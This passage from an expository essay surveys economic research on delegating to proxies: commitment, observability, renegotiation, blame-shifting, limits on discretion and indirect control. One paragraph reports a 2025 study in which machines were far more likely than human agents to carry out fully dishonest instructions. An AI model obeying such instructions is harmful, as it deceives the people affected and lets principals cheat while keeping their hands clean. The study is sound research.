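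Several other results make Katz's objection less general than it first seems. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, grant that the objection may be intuitively convincing but say the formal analysis isn't obvious. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe cases in which a principal benefits from a proxy even though outsiders can't observe the delegation and she could have played the game herself. The benefit depends on whether she gives him instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely outsiders are to observe the arrangement.

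In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2003) find that a principal who delegates to other firms can commit herself through hidden or changeable contracts if and only if she uses several firms under separate ownership. A manufacturer with several independent dealers might be an example. Each dealer knows that the manufacturer could later change the others' contracts at his expense, which limits the terms he will accept. An outsider who understands this can rule out some contracts without seeing any. The arrangement can make the dealers more or less aggressive, depending on how they compete among themselves.

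In theory, a secret contract with a proxy can change the result of a game, but the theory does little to predict which result will follow. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, by Koçkesen, covers the case where both sides can hire proxies. A large set of outcomes is then possible, namely any Nash equilibrium of the original game in which both principals get more than they could guarantee themselves.

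### When outsiders see imperfectly

Schelling also thought that a commitment works only if the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, found that even a slight chance of misreading a first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of moving first. His result is relevant to proxies because a principal who instructs one also moves first and hopes that an outsider will react to the move.

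In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example on a computer. A leader and a follower each choose S or C. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and each get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making her own, the leader plays S, the follower also plays S, and the leader gets 5.

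Now suppose the follower has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the leader's choice. If she is certain that he plays S, she will play S even when she sees C, because she will assume that she has misread him. But then he can switch to C and get 6, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without random choices, both play C, just as they would if she couldn't see his choice at all.

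In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If players can randomise, another equilibrium exists in which the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A follower who sees C is then as likely to be looking at a misread S as at a real C. She sometimes responds with S and sometimes with C, in proportions that leave the leader no better off playing C. He gets about 4.99 on average, so the noise barely reduces his payoff. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower sees correctly at least 75 per cent of the time.

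Both outcomes are mathematically possible. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment testing which one people reach. In it, 120 economics students played a similar game for money, with a new opponent in each of five rounds. When followers had a 1 per cent chance of a false signal, 13 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With a 10 per cent chance, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session, also with a 10 per cent chance, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 3 of 11 to 9.

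Followers mostly trusted the signals. Across all the noisy sessions, they answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. The groups were small and the players had only two options, but a little noise doesn't seem to destroy commitment among people who have time to learn. Noise matters more in a first encounter. With perfect signals, 15 of 20 leaders chose S in the first round, about twice as many as with 10 per cent noise.

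Outsiders may also have to spend time or money to find out what a proxy's instructions are. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy 2013) shows that in many standard games, if looking takes even a little time or money, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower (here, the outsider) couldn't look at all. The reason is similar to Bagwell's, because a follower who is sure what she will find won't spend either to look.

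Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, reply that hardly anyone is completely sure about another person's behavior. A follower with any doubt would give something up to learn what the leader has done, which gives the leader a chance to influence the follower. Their reply is convincing for rivals who barely know each other, but less so for old opponents who think they have nothing left to learn.

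They also give an example in which the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly or not at all. The leader gets 6 if both firms produce a normal amount, 7 if he produces more and the follower gives way, and 4 if he produces more and she doesn't. He gets 10 if he produces the normal amount and she gives way anyway. If neither firm randomises, he can sustain the higher output only if she has at least a 3/4 chance of seeing his choice. Otherwise he would do better to cut back and hope she doesn't see it. If her chance is 2/3 or less, both firms produce the normal amount. These thresholds apply only to this example, but they show why an owner who wants to impress a rival may need more than a few rumours.

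### When the principal can change the instructions in private

Even a public contract is not a commitment if the principal and the proxy can agree to cancel it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why the principal and proxy will usually want to do so. A proxy deters an outsider because he would respond to defiance in a way that hurts his own side. Once the outsider has defied him, the principal and the proxy can both gain by agreeing on a less harmful response.

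Suppose an outsider can offer a principal either 1 or 2 of 3 units and keep the rest. The principal hires a proxy under a contract that rewards the proxy for refusing the smaller share. If the outsider offers 1 anyway, refusing would leave the principal and the proxy with nothing, so they change the contract, accept the 1 and divide it. The outsider foresees this and offers 1. If the principal and proxy can change their contract freely and both know what the outsider has offered, hiring the proxy doesn't change the offer.

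*Commitments with Third Parties* (Green 1990) similarly concludes that a proxy can improve the principal's result only if the principal can cut off further communication with the proxy, or between the proxy and the opponent. If all three can go on bargaining, the principal never does better than she would have done alone. For example, the pizza clerk's inability to agree to a lower price would help the owner much less if the owner were willing to discuss the price by phone.

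Commitment can survive renegotiation if the principal can't see what the outsider did. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's version of the bargaining game, the proxy keeps whatever the outsider gives him but must pay the principal 2 if he accepts an offer and 0.5 if he refuses. If the outsider offers 2, the proxy breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing, so he accepts. If the outsider offers 1, the proxy loses 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so he refuses. He would like to tell the principal that the offer was low and ask her to take less than 2. But she can't check, and suspects that he received 2 and wants to keep the difference, so she insists on full payment. Her distrust benefits her because the outsider, knowing that the proxy will refuse 1, offers 2.

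This protection fails if the proxy can suggest a change that the principal will like regardless of what the outsider did. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this with a second game, which could represent two firms choosing a technical standard. The outsider chooses first. If the proxy chooses the same standard, the side that prefers that standard gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they choose different standards, both get 0.

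The principal wants the proxy to insist on her standard, so the contract makes the proxy pay her 2 if he chooses it and at least 3 if he chooses the outsider's. If the outsider has already chosen his own standard, the proxy will lose 2 by insisting on hers. The proxy therefore offers to pay her 2.5 whichever standard he chooses. She accepts because 2.5 is more than the 2 she would otherwise receive, and she doesn't need to know what the outsider did. The proxy then adopts the outsider's standard and loses only 1.5. The outsider anticipates this and chooses the standard he prefers.

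Other obstacles can keep a contract in place. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a model by Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with its union to discourage a competitor from entering the market. The competitor can see the contract, and the firm and the union can renegotiate it after the competitor decides whether to enter. But by then the firm knows something the union doesn't, which can keep them from agreeing on a change. The original contract may therefore still deter the competitor.

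### Testing a particular arrangement

Whether a proxy's instructions help depends first on who sees them. A homeowner can forbid her agent to sell below 290,000, but this won't help her if the buyer has only the agent's word for it, which is cheap talk. If the buyer knows that she has hired an agent but not on what terms, his inference depends on what she would gain by hiring an ordinary one. He has reason to think that this agent is tough if she would gain nothing, but he learns little if she simply dislikes showing strangers round her house, since an ordinary agent would spare her that too.

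The clause's force also depends on whether the principal can change the instructions in private. If the owner and the agent can cancel the clause by phone, the buyer should offer 275,000 and wait for them to do it. The clause has more force if changing it requires the consent of someone with a reason to refuse. It may also survive if the owner can't tell a genuinely low offer from an agent's excuse. Her promise to the buyer not to change it isn't enough, because she will gain by breaking it if the buyer sticks to the low offer.

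Finally, the choice of proxy depends on whether the outside party can still react to it. A buyer who has already made a final offer of 280,000 can't raise it because of a clause he reads the next day, so the clause can only lose the seller the sale. If the outside party can still react, the choice depends on how. An aggressive proxy works better against a rival that cuts its output when it expects a fight, while a soft one works better against a rival that matches price cuts.

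If the instructions fail any part of this test, the principal should usually choose a proxy whose goals are close to her own. In the quantity example, a hidden instruction to treat the cost as 3/8 reduces her profit by about 14 per cent.

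## Using a proxy to avoid blame

A principal who wants to avoid blame often needs to hide her instructions to her proxy, whereas an owner who wants to scare off a rival needs the rival to see them. Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and to hand out favours themselves. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) quote him and give a modern equivalent, the McShane Group, which lends interim executives to firms in trouble. The company advertises that such an executive can make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders start with a clean slate.

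### What blame costs, and who pays for it

Blame lowers the principal's payoff. Customers may leave, voters may turn against her, a court may fine her, or she may feel guilty. Suppose success in the numerical example harms somebody, and the outside party responds with penalties totalling 20. If the principal acts directly, she now keeps 100 − 60 − 20 = 20. If she uses a proxy whose effort she can't see, and the outside party still blames only her, she expects 0.8 × (100 − 40 − 20) = 32.

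Now suppose the outside party blames the proxy for most of the harm, so that he loses 14 and she loses only 6. If he foresees this loss, a bonus of 40 is no longer enough to make effort worthwhile for him, and she has to add 14 to compensate him for the blame. With a bonus of 54, she expects 0.8 × (100 − 54 − 6) = 32, the same as before.

She gains from using a proxy if he minds the blame less than she does or doesn't foresee it. An interim executive who is about to leave town may lose only 4 from the outside party's anger, where a permanent manager would lose 14. A bonus of 44 is then enough, and her expected payoff is 40. She also gains if the outside party punishes less in total when a proxy is involved, or if using one spares her some guilt that he doesn't feel instead.

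### Who gets the punishment

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether delegating a choice shifts the blame for it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four: a principal, a possible proxy and two receivers. The principal could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and the proxy 9 each and the receivers 1 each. She could also hand the choice to the proxy, who couldn't refuse it. One receiver, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from the others. The receivers knew who had made the choice.

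In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a principal who chose the unfair split herself. If she delegated and the proxy chose it, they took 1.31 from her and 3.96 from him. Delegating was also the most profitable option, because 8 of the 20 proxies who got the choice were unfair. Principals earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, 4.80 by choosing the fair split and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one. In this version, 56 per cent of principals delegated, compared with 17 per cent in a version without punishment.

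Receivers shifted blame from the principal to the proxy but didn't reduce it. The two together lost 5.02 points when the principal made the unfair choice and 5.27 when the proxy made it. The proxy kept about 8.25 points in the first case and about 5.04 in the second, so he would have had good reason to refuse the job or ask for a fee. The rules allowed neither, so the experiment probably overstates what a principal would gain from a proxy who can bargain.

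A competitive market may reduce the total harm done by people who get bad terms. In the experiment in *Delegating Responsibility to the Market*, a powerful trader could let competition among possible partners set the terms of trade. People who got bad terms then blamed the trader less and their competitors more. They also did more harm to their competitors, but that harm rose by less than the harm to the trader fell.

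### Whether observers reason back to the principal

Choosing a proxy who may well act unfairly is itself a choice, and sensible observers who can see it should blame the principal for it. Receivers took 4.27 points from a principal who chose the unfair split herself and 0.19 from one who chose the fair split. If they treated a 40 per cent chance of the unfair split as 40 per cent of the offence, they would take about 0.4 × 4.27 + 0.6 × 0.19 = 1.8 points from a principal who delegated. They would also take the same amount whatever the proxy did, because her decision was the same in either case. The actual receivers took 1.31 points if the proxy was unfair and 0.24 if he was fair, or about 0.7 on average.

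Bartling and Fischbacher varied the game to find out what would make receivers look beyond the person who made the final choice. The table gives the average number of points receivers deducted when the split was unfair.

| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Taken from principal | Taken from proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | Principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| | Proxy | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Principal can delegate only to a die | Principal | 4.64 | 0.35 |
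| | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Principal can only be fair or delegate | Proxy | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Main version played ten times | Principal | 3.43 | 0.50 |
| | Proxy | 0.86 | 3.09 |

The die had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split, the same as the proxies in the main version. Yet receivers took more than twice as much from a principal who had relied on the die as from one who had relied on a person. A principal who used the die lost about 1.5 points on average, including the rolls that came up fair, which is not far below the 2.0 that the odds alone would justify. So receivers can trace the outcome back to the principal, and they do it much more readily when there is nobody else to blame.

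I would have expected the third version to have a similar effect, since a principal who wanted the unfair split could get it only by delegating.

The receivers took only slightly more from the principal than in the main version, and the difference could easily be chance, though they did punish the proxy less. They also did not learn to punish the principal more with practice. The pattern of punishment stayed the same over ten rounds with changing partners, while the share of principals who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

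Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. Observers start with a belief about how likely the unfair outcome is, and each person is responsible in proportion to how much their action raises that probability. In the main version, 6 of the 36 principals chose the unfair split themselves and 8 more got it through a proxy, so an observer who knew these figures would start at 14/36, or 39 per cent. Delegating raises the probability to 40 per cent, and the proxy's unfair choice raises it to 100. The principal caused about one point of the 61-point increase, so she is about 2 per cent responsible. Chance can't be responsible, so a principal who raises the probability by rolling a die is fully responsible if it comes up unfair.

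This measure accounts for 42 per cent of the variation in punishment, compared with 29 per cent for a measure of how unkind each person's action was and 21 per cent for one based only on the outcome. But it understates the principal's share of the blame, since she received about a quarter of the punishment when her proxy was unfair. It also implies that if every principal delegates, none of them is responsible, because delegating doesn't raise the probability above what observers already expected. A principal may therefore escape blame most easily where using a proxy is normal.

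In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the proxy made a real choice, so it is reasonable to blame him for it. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested a game in which the principal leaves her proxy much less choice. She could split 10 dollars with a poorer receiver, or sell an intermediary the right to split it at a price she set. The intermediary couldn't refuse the sale. A fourth player could then reduce the principal's earnings, but no one else's. Each of the 64 participants played every role once.

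When the principal kept all 10 dollars herself, the fourth player took 5.22 dollars from her on average. When she sold the game for 10 dollars and the receiver got nothing, the fourth player took 4.30. At a profit of 7 dollars, the punishment was about 2 dollars either way, so using an intermediary reduced punishment mainly when the principal was very greedy. Participants also differed considerably, with 28 of the 64 punishing direct action more harshly than indirect action more often than they punished indirect action more harshly.

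Coffman tested whether participants punished sales less only because they didn't realise that selling the game would hurt the receiver. The 46 participants who expected an intermediary to make the split less equal also punished profits from a sale less, as did participants in a separate "Reflection Treatment". In another version, with 24 participants, the principal could make the intermediary take the full 10 dollars from the receiver and pass it on. She lost 6.38 dollars in punishment for this, compared with 7.67 for keeping the money herself. Coffman concludes that people judge an act by the fairness of its direct consequences, and that an intermediary puts some distance between the principal and the result. The same distance reduces the reward for giving to charity, which supports Machiavelli's advice about favours.

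The effect isn't reliable, however. When Coffman's principal could instead allow a third party to take money from the receiver, the punishment for a profit of 10 dollars was 3.67, against 4.08 without the third party, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A proxy who only delivers the bad news can even make things worse. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told receivers how much they would get. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision maker, announced an unfair split. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message.

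### Speaking through an intermediary

The observers in these experiments could see who had done what. In other settings observers often can't, and then even one who reasons perfectly will divide the blame between the principal and the proxy. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li, 2010) models a government with private evidence about, say, a military threat. The government can announce the evidence itself or give it to a newspaper that has none of its own. The public acts on what it hears and later learns whether the threat was real, but never learns what the government told the newspaper.

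The government and the newspaper may each be honest or biased. Honest ones pass on what they know. Biased ones want the public to believe in the threat, but they also want to look honest afterwards.

Suppose a threat is as likely as not and the evidence is right 80 per cent of the time. The government and the newspaper each have an even chance of being biased, and a biased source always reports a threat. When the government announces a threat directly, the public puts the probability of a threat at 0.6. When the newspaper reports one, the public puts it at only 0.54, because the newspaper may have made it up. A report of no threat from either source lowers the probability to 0.2. Using the newspaper therefore reduces the effect of a lie on public opinion from 0.4 to 0.34, or by about a seventh.

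The newspaper also protects the government if the threat turns out not to exist. The public would then think the government had only a 1/6 chance of being honest after a direct announcement, but a 3/8 chance after a newspaper report. If the public had heard that there was no threat, it would have been certain that the government was honest, so using the newspaper cuts the loss of reputation by a quarter. Li shows that sharing the blame matters more than the loss of credibility to a government deciding whether to lie, provided that a biased newspaper would push the same story. Once the public knows that the report was wrong, it suspects the newspaper more than it did when the report came out.

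A biased government therefore lies at least as much through a newspaper as it would in its own name. Whether it prefers the newspaper depends on how much it cares about its reputation. Let *r* be the value it places on looking certainly honest instead of certainly biased, relative to the value of moving the public from complete disbelief to complete belief. With the figures above, and a newspaper that cares little about its own reputation:

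- if *r* is below about 0.48, a biased government uses direct announcements more often than an honest one would, because it wants to be believed and can bear the blame;
- if *r* is between about 0.48 and 0.57, it uses the newspaper more often than an honest one would;
- if *r* is higher, it uses each route as often as an honest government, because favouring either would only give it away.

The middle range is narrow in this example and would shift with different numbers. Within it, a biased government may do better with a less respected newspaper, because a paper that everyone trusts makes the story more persuasive but takes little of the blame when the story proves false. Li finds that near the top of the range, the government is more likely to use a newspaper if the public thinks it is less objective, so a newspaper that depends on leaks may benefit from looking biased.

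The model also suggests a remedy for people who can't influence the government directly. If a biased newspaper has more to lose by printing falsehoods, it becomes more truthful. The government does too, because the newspaper will no longer share as much of the blame. Stricter rules about anonymous sources could have this effect. The remedy can backfire if the newspaper and the government have opposite biases. When an anti-war paper becomes more truthful, a pro-war government lies more.

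### Sparing one's own conscience

When Bartling and Fischbacher ran their experiment without punishment, 6 of 35 principals still delegated, although they would have earned more on average by choosing the unfair split themselves. The researchers suggest that these principals wanted the money without having to see themselves as greedy.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) studied this motive in *Self-Interest through Delegation*. In repeated rounds, principals either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Principals could look for a ruthless agent, unlike in Zurich, where a random draw assigned the proxies. Agents who wanted the work therefore had a reason to share less than their competitors. The result can be harsher than anything the principal would have done herself,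 even though she only picked an agent, and the agent may think he was just doing his job.

Vague instructions are another way to avoid asking outright for something shameful. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. They gave some machines explicit rules and steered others by choosing training examples or setting a broad goal. People sought more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. They didn't have to fool an observer, so this is evidence more about the principal's conscience than about blame from others. Machines were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions written in ordinary language. Specific prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

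Pay for results can work as a vague instruction too. In the numerical example without penalties, the proxy gets the bonus of 40 for success however he achieves it. Suppose a dishonest shortcut would raise his chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95. It would add 0.15 × 40 = 6 to his expected pay, so he will take it if less than 6 is enough to overcome his scruples and his fear of getting caught. The principal's expected gain then rises from 48 to 57 without her mentioning the shortcut. If she keeps the proxies with the best results and replaces the others, she will tend to end up with less scrupulous proxies, whether or not she means to.

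A principal who delegates the choice gives up control over it. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, principals couldn't tell their proxies what to do, and 12 of the 20 proxies who got the choice picked the fair split. A principal who wanted to be sure of her 9 points had to choose the unfair split herself and take the punishment.

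## How much power to give a proxy and how to keep it in line

Making a proxy more capable helps the principal, but it often also improves what he can do without her. Suppose that in the numerical example she can equip him so that effort raises the chance of success to 0.9 instead of 0.8. The bonus that makes effort worthwhile falls from 40 to 20 / 0.6, or about 33, and she expects to keep 60 instead of 48, before paying for the equipment. But he may be able to use the equipment elsewhere. Once his outside option is worth more than 10, she loses a point for every further point it is worth, and at 22 she is back to 48. Rifles are useful to a militia whoever it fights for, so they increase the payment it can demand more than maps of one valley would.

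A proxy may not want the power either. *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist* (Powell, 2019) cites a study by Biddle and colleagues of American military aid. Washington wants its ally to build a strong, politically independent army, but the ally's rulers often see such an army as more dangerous than the terrorists it would fight.

### How much discretion to allow

Bengt Holmström began the formal study of discretion around 1980. In the standard model that grew out of his work, the principal can't pay the proxy for good decisions. She can only name a set of permitted actions, the *delegation set*, and let the proxy choose from it.

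Suppose an owner's ideal size for a new factory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only her manager knows the ideal size, and he always wants a factory 0.2 larger. Her loss is the square of the difference between the size he builds and her ideal. If he has full discretion, the difference is always 0.2 and she loses 0.04. If she decides without him, she builds 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. Her best choice is to let him build any size up to 0.8, which reduces her average loss to 0.029. The cap constrains him only when her ideal is above 0.6, and in those cases her ideal averages 0.8. If his bias is λ, the best cap is 1 − λ. Once the bias reaches one half, he has no useful discretion left.

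She could also ask him for advice and make the decision herself. Wouter Dessein compared this with delegation in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The manager's advice is cheap talk, which he is tempted to exaggerate. With a bias of 0.2, the most he can credibly tell her is whether her ideal is above or below 0.1. She then builds 0.55 or 0.05. A manager who knows that her ideal is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, halfway between the two, so he has no reason to lie. Her average loss is 0.061, more than if she gave him full discretion. Dessein found that in examples like this one, delegating is better than asking whenever advice can convey any information. Above a bias of about 0.29, she would rather build 0.5 without consulting him than give him full discretion, though a cap is still better than either.

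Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A minister who has no time to study a question has formal authority but may sign whatever her officials draft. In their model, the principal and the agent each look for a good project, and a principal who finds one overrules the agent. If she finds one half the time, his search matters only the other half of the time, so he searches less. If she gives him formal authority, he searches harder, but she must accept some projects that she would have rejected. A busy principal can keep formal authority and still get some of this extra effort, because her subordinates know that she will seldom overrule them.

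To choose the cap of 0.8, the owner had to know how likely each size was. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and wants to minimize her worst-case loss. If the bias is 0.5, that loss is 0.25 whether she gives the manager full discretion or always builds a factory of size 0.5. She can reduce it to about 0.167 by asking the manager to report what he knows and drawing the size from a lottery that depends on his report. Up to 0.5, higher reports lead to larger factories on average, but also to more risk. All reports of 0.5 or more lead to the same lottery.

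The manager reports truthfully because exaggerating would make the outcome more uncertain. If he knows that the owner's ideal is 0.25, he wants 0.75 and could get that on average by reporting 0.5, but he does better to tell the truth and accept an average of about 0.6. Few owners would decide on a factory by lottery, but a budget committee that becomes less predictable as requests get larger has a similar effect. With a bias of only 0.2, the lotteries barely help, reducing the worst-case loss from 0.040 to 0.039. An owner in an unfamiliar market therefore loses little by trusting a manager who only slightly disagrees with her.

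### Limiting the deals a proxy may make

Many proxies negotiate with other people, so the principal has to decide what they may offer. In *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026), a principal can't talk to the outside party but can restrict the menus of contracts her delegate may offer him. For example, an organisation may let a purchasing division buy from a supplier. The division knows how useful the goods are but cares too little about what they cost.

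Thereze and Vaidya show that, under some conditions on what the division may know, the organisation should let it make any offer that keeps expected spending within a cap. Suppose the value the division puts on each unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the unit is worth four-fifths as much to the organisation. The cap should then equal what a division with a value of 2/3 would choose to spend. Divisions with higher values have an average value of 5/6, so a unit is worth on average four-fifths of that, or 2/3, to the organisation. As with the factory, the principal sets the limit at what she would want on average in the cases where it applies. If suppliers with high costs are relatively common, she doesn't have to review the menus, because a list of maximum prices for each quantity works just as well.

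Delegating can leave a principal worse off even if the delegate is neither lazy nor extravagant, because his offer can reveal what he knows. The outside party must then be willing to accept the deal, and to choose honestly among the options, even after learning that information. A principal who dealt with both of them directly could keep each from learning the other's information. Sometimes the principal loses nothing by delegating, as when a seller uses an intermediary but controls the resale price and promises to buy back unsold goods. But suppose two partners with similar shares want to transfer the whole business to whichever of them values it more. A mediator who hears from both can arrange this without a subsidy, but if one partner must make the other an offer, no set of permitted offers will always achieve it, however they divide the ownership.

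### Controlling a proxy by force

A cap is useful only if someone enforces it. An empire that relies on a border chief to prevent raids has no court to appeal to, and it may not know whether a raid happened because he was negligent or unlucky. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models a government in this position.

The numerical example fits their model if the proxy is unpaid and the task recurs every period. Success now means a quiet period, and a disturbance costs the principal 100. She can intervene and keep order herself at a cost of 60, or leave it to the proxy. If she leaves it to him, he can make an effort that she can't see. This costs him 20 and lowers the chance of a disturbance from 0.7 to 0.2, so her expected loss falls from 70 to 20.

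She can also use more force than she needs to keep order. Suppose the proxy normally loses 50 a period when she intervenes, and that if she spends *i* on extra force, his loss rises to 50 + 10√*i*. The extra force prevents no disturbances and serves only to punish him, like a curfew imposed on quiet neighbourhoods as well as riotous ones.

If the two met only once, the proxy would make no effort. The principal would intervene, since 60 is less than 70, and she would use no extra force. When they meet repeatedly, she can do better by leaving him alone and sometimes intervening after a disturbance. He then makes the effort because it reduces his risk of punishment.

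In this equilibrium the proxy makes the effort whenever the principal leaves him alone, so every intervention punishes him for bad luck. She knows this, but if she forgave him, he would have no reason to make the effort next time. Since bad luck always comes eventually, even the best arrangement available to them includes costly interventions.

The interventions also have to end. The principal can always keep order herself for 60 a period, so she will use extra force and spend more than 60 today only if she expects to spend less later, when the proxy is keeping order again. If she fails to punish him, he stops making an effort and she loses that future saving. The more force she uses, the sooner cooperation must resume for it to be worthwhile.

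The table shows this for a discount factor of 0.9, so a payoff next period counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. The last column gives her average discounted cost over all future periods, starting from a period of cooperation.

| Extra force, cost per period | Proxy's loss per period of intervention | Average length of intervention, in periods | Chance that a disturbance triggers intervention | Principal's average cost |
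|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | permanent | 20% | 30.7 |
| 4 | 70 | 74 | 12% | 27.0 |
| 16 | 90 | 19 | 11% | 26.4 |
| 36 | 110 | 8 | 11% | 26.8 |
| 100 | 150 | 3 | 15% | 28.6 |

At low levels, extra force makes the threat worse for the proxy, so the principal can forgive more disturbances. At high levels, it adds less and less to his suffering, while the intervention has to be much shorter. The best level in the example is 16, where one more unit of force would add 1.25 to his loss. Prolonging the intervention by a period leaves the principal 56 worse off than a period of cooperation would, and leaves the proxy 70 worse off, so he also loses 1.25 for each unit she loses.

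In Padró i Miquel and Yared's full model, a principal who could bind herself would instead threaten to intervene permanently, but only after enough large disturbances. Disturbances vary in size, and the largest are the best evidence of negligence. Both sides would gain from this threat because she would seldom have to carry it out.

Their model also predicts that interventions become harsher, shorter and more frequent if effort becomes harder for the proxy, perhaps because he would have to fight his own supporters. If using force hurts the principal less, or disturbances hurt her more, interventions become harsher but less frequent. She can also pay the proxy for quiet periods, and pay alone may be enough if the players are patient and have good luck at the start. If she can replace him easily, she should do that instead of intervening. And if he could pay large enough fines, she would never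 need force, for the same reason that a proxy with money to forfeit earns no rent.

Padró i Miquel and Yared compare the model with Roman policy on the Rhine. In AD 9 Arminius, a Germanic noble whom the Romans had made a citizen, destroyed three legions. The Romans fought a brutal campaign in AD 14–16, and then the emperor Tiberius recalled his general and went back to relying on the tribes. The Romans sent expeditions in response to further raids in AD 21, 42 and 50. These temporary, repeated punishments fit the model. But Arminius's revolt was an open betrayal, so the episode provides little evidence about the model's less obvious claim that a principal will punish a proxy who has probably done his best.

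### When the proxy needs the problem

Keeping order is a task that never ends, but a proxy who solves other kinds of problems for good may lose his job. In the numerical example, a proxy whose effort the principal can't see earns a rent of 12. If he earns it every period, his future rents at a discount factor of 0.9 are worth 12 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 108 today. He loses all of that if his effort ends the problem permanently. In a model by Nicholson (2018), which Powell describes, a proxy fighting insurgents holds back for this reason.

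The principal could easily afford to pay the proxy 108 in compensation, since the problem costs her 52 a period in failures and pay, or 468 in future costs discounted the same way. But he has to believe that she will pay him once she no longer needs him.

Better monitoring would remove the hidden-effort rent, but Powell shows that the proxy may hold back even if the principal sees everything he does. The argument requires that solving the problem both leave the proxy with a lasting harm, such as a new enemy on his border, and take away his means of hurting the principal if she stops paying. She can't safely pay him in advance, because he may keep the money and do nothing, and if he does the work first, he will have no way to make her pay.

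In Powell's model, the principal pays the proxy *x* each period, and he then chooses the probability *e* that the problem ends. Choosing a high probability costs him nothing at the time, but once the problem is gone he bears a cost of *a* every period. If he does less than they agreed, she stops paying and deals with the problem herself. If her intervention wouldn't hurt him, the most he will do with a discount factor of β is

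*e* = β(1 − β)*x* / [β(1 − β)*x* + *a*].

Suppose she can pay at most 50 a period, and solving the problem would cost him 20 a period. At a discount factor of 0.9, he solves it with a probability of about 0.18 each period, so it lasts 5 or 6 periods on average. At 0.99 it lasts about 41 periods, and at 0.999 about 400. Patience makes cooperation harder here, though it usually makes it easier, because a patient proxy gives more weight to the lasting cost. That cost has a present value of 200 at 0.9 and 2,000 at 0.99, while she can still offer only 50 a period.

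She may keep employing him anyway. If the unsolved problem costs her 100 a period and dealing with it herself costs 60, her average cost with the proxy is about 50 at a discount factor of 0.9. She may know exactly what he is doing and have no better option, though an outsider who sees her paying year after year for a problem that never goes away might think she is being fooled.

Unlimited payments would remove most of the loss in Powell's model, but the payer would probably have to borrow the money, and the lenders would have to trust her in turn. She can also ask for less than a permanent solution. Powell considers a state that will not dismantle its nuclear programme because it would lose its only means of getting paid. It may still suspend the programme in return for regular payments, since it can restart if they stop. The agreement can also require it to make restarting slow, but if the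 delay is too long, the other side would do better to stop paying and accept the eventual restart. If the programme is worth 20 a period to that state and costs the other side 100, the longest sustainable delay at a discount factor of 0.9 is about 14 periods.

### Proxies who employ proxies

A state that wants to arm rebels often has to go through one of their neighbours. Karlén and Rauta (2023), in *Dealers and brokers in civil wars*, call this "dual delegation" and list many cases. Israel sent weapons to Sudanese rebels through Uganda, and France supplied Biafra through Côte d'Ivoire and Gabon. Nobody knows how common the practice is, because the main datasets record each supporter's link to the rebels but not the links between supporters.

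Every link in a chain of proxies needs its own incentives. Suppose the principal in the numerical example can't pay the fighters herself. She promises an intermediary an amount *W* for success and expects him to give the fighters the bonus of 40 that makes them try. If he does, he expects 0.8 × (*W* − 40). If he promises them nothing, they make no effort, and he expects 0.3 × *W*, so he passes the bonus on only if *W* is at least 64. Paying him 64 leaves her with an expected 0.8 × 36 = 28.8, which is less than the 40 she would get from acting directly or the 30 from an idle, unpaid proxy.

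Karlén and Rauta distinguish two kinds of intermediary. A *broker* largely shares the principal's goals, while a *dealer* uses his position to pursue his own. In the example, a broker who values success at 24 for his own reasons will pass on the full bonus even if the principal pays him only 40. She then keeps 48, as much as if she had hired the fighters herself. She can get the same result from a dealer if she can check that the fighters are promised their 40, but she often uses an intermediary because she can't reach the fighters herself. Karlén and Rauta find that dealers also choose which rebels to support and direct those rebels' operations, so the principal may end up arming a group she would not have chosen.

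### When a rival bids for the same proxy

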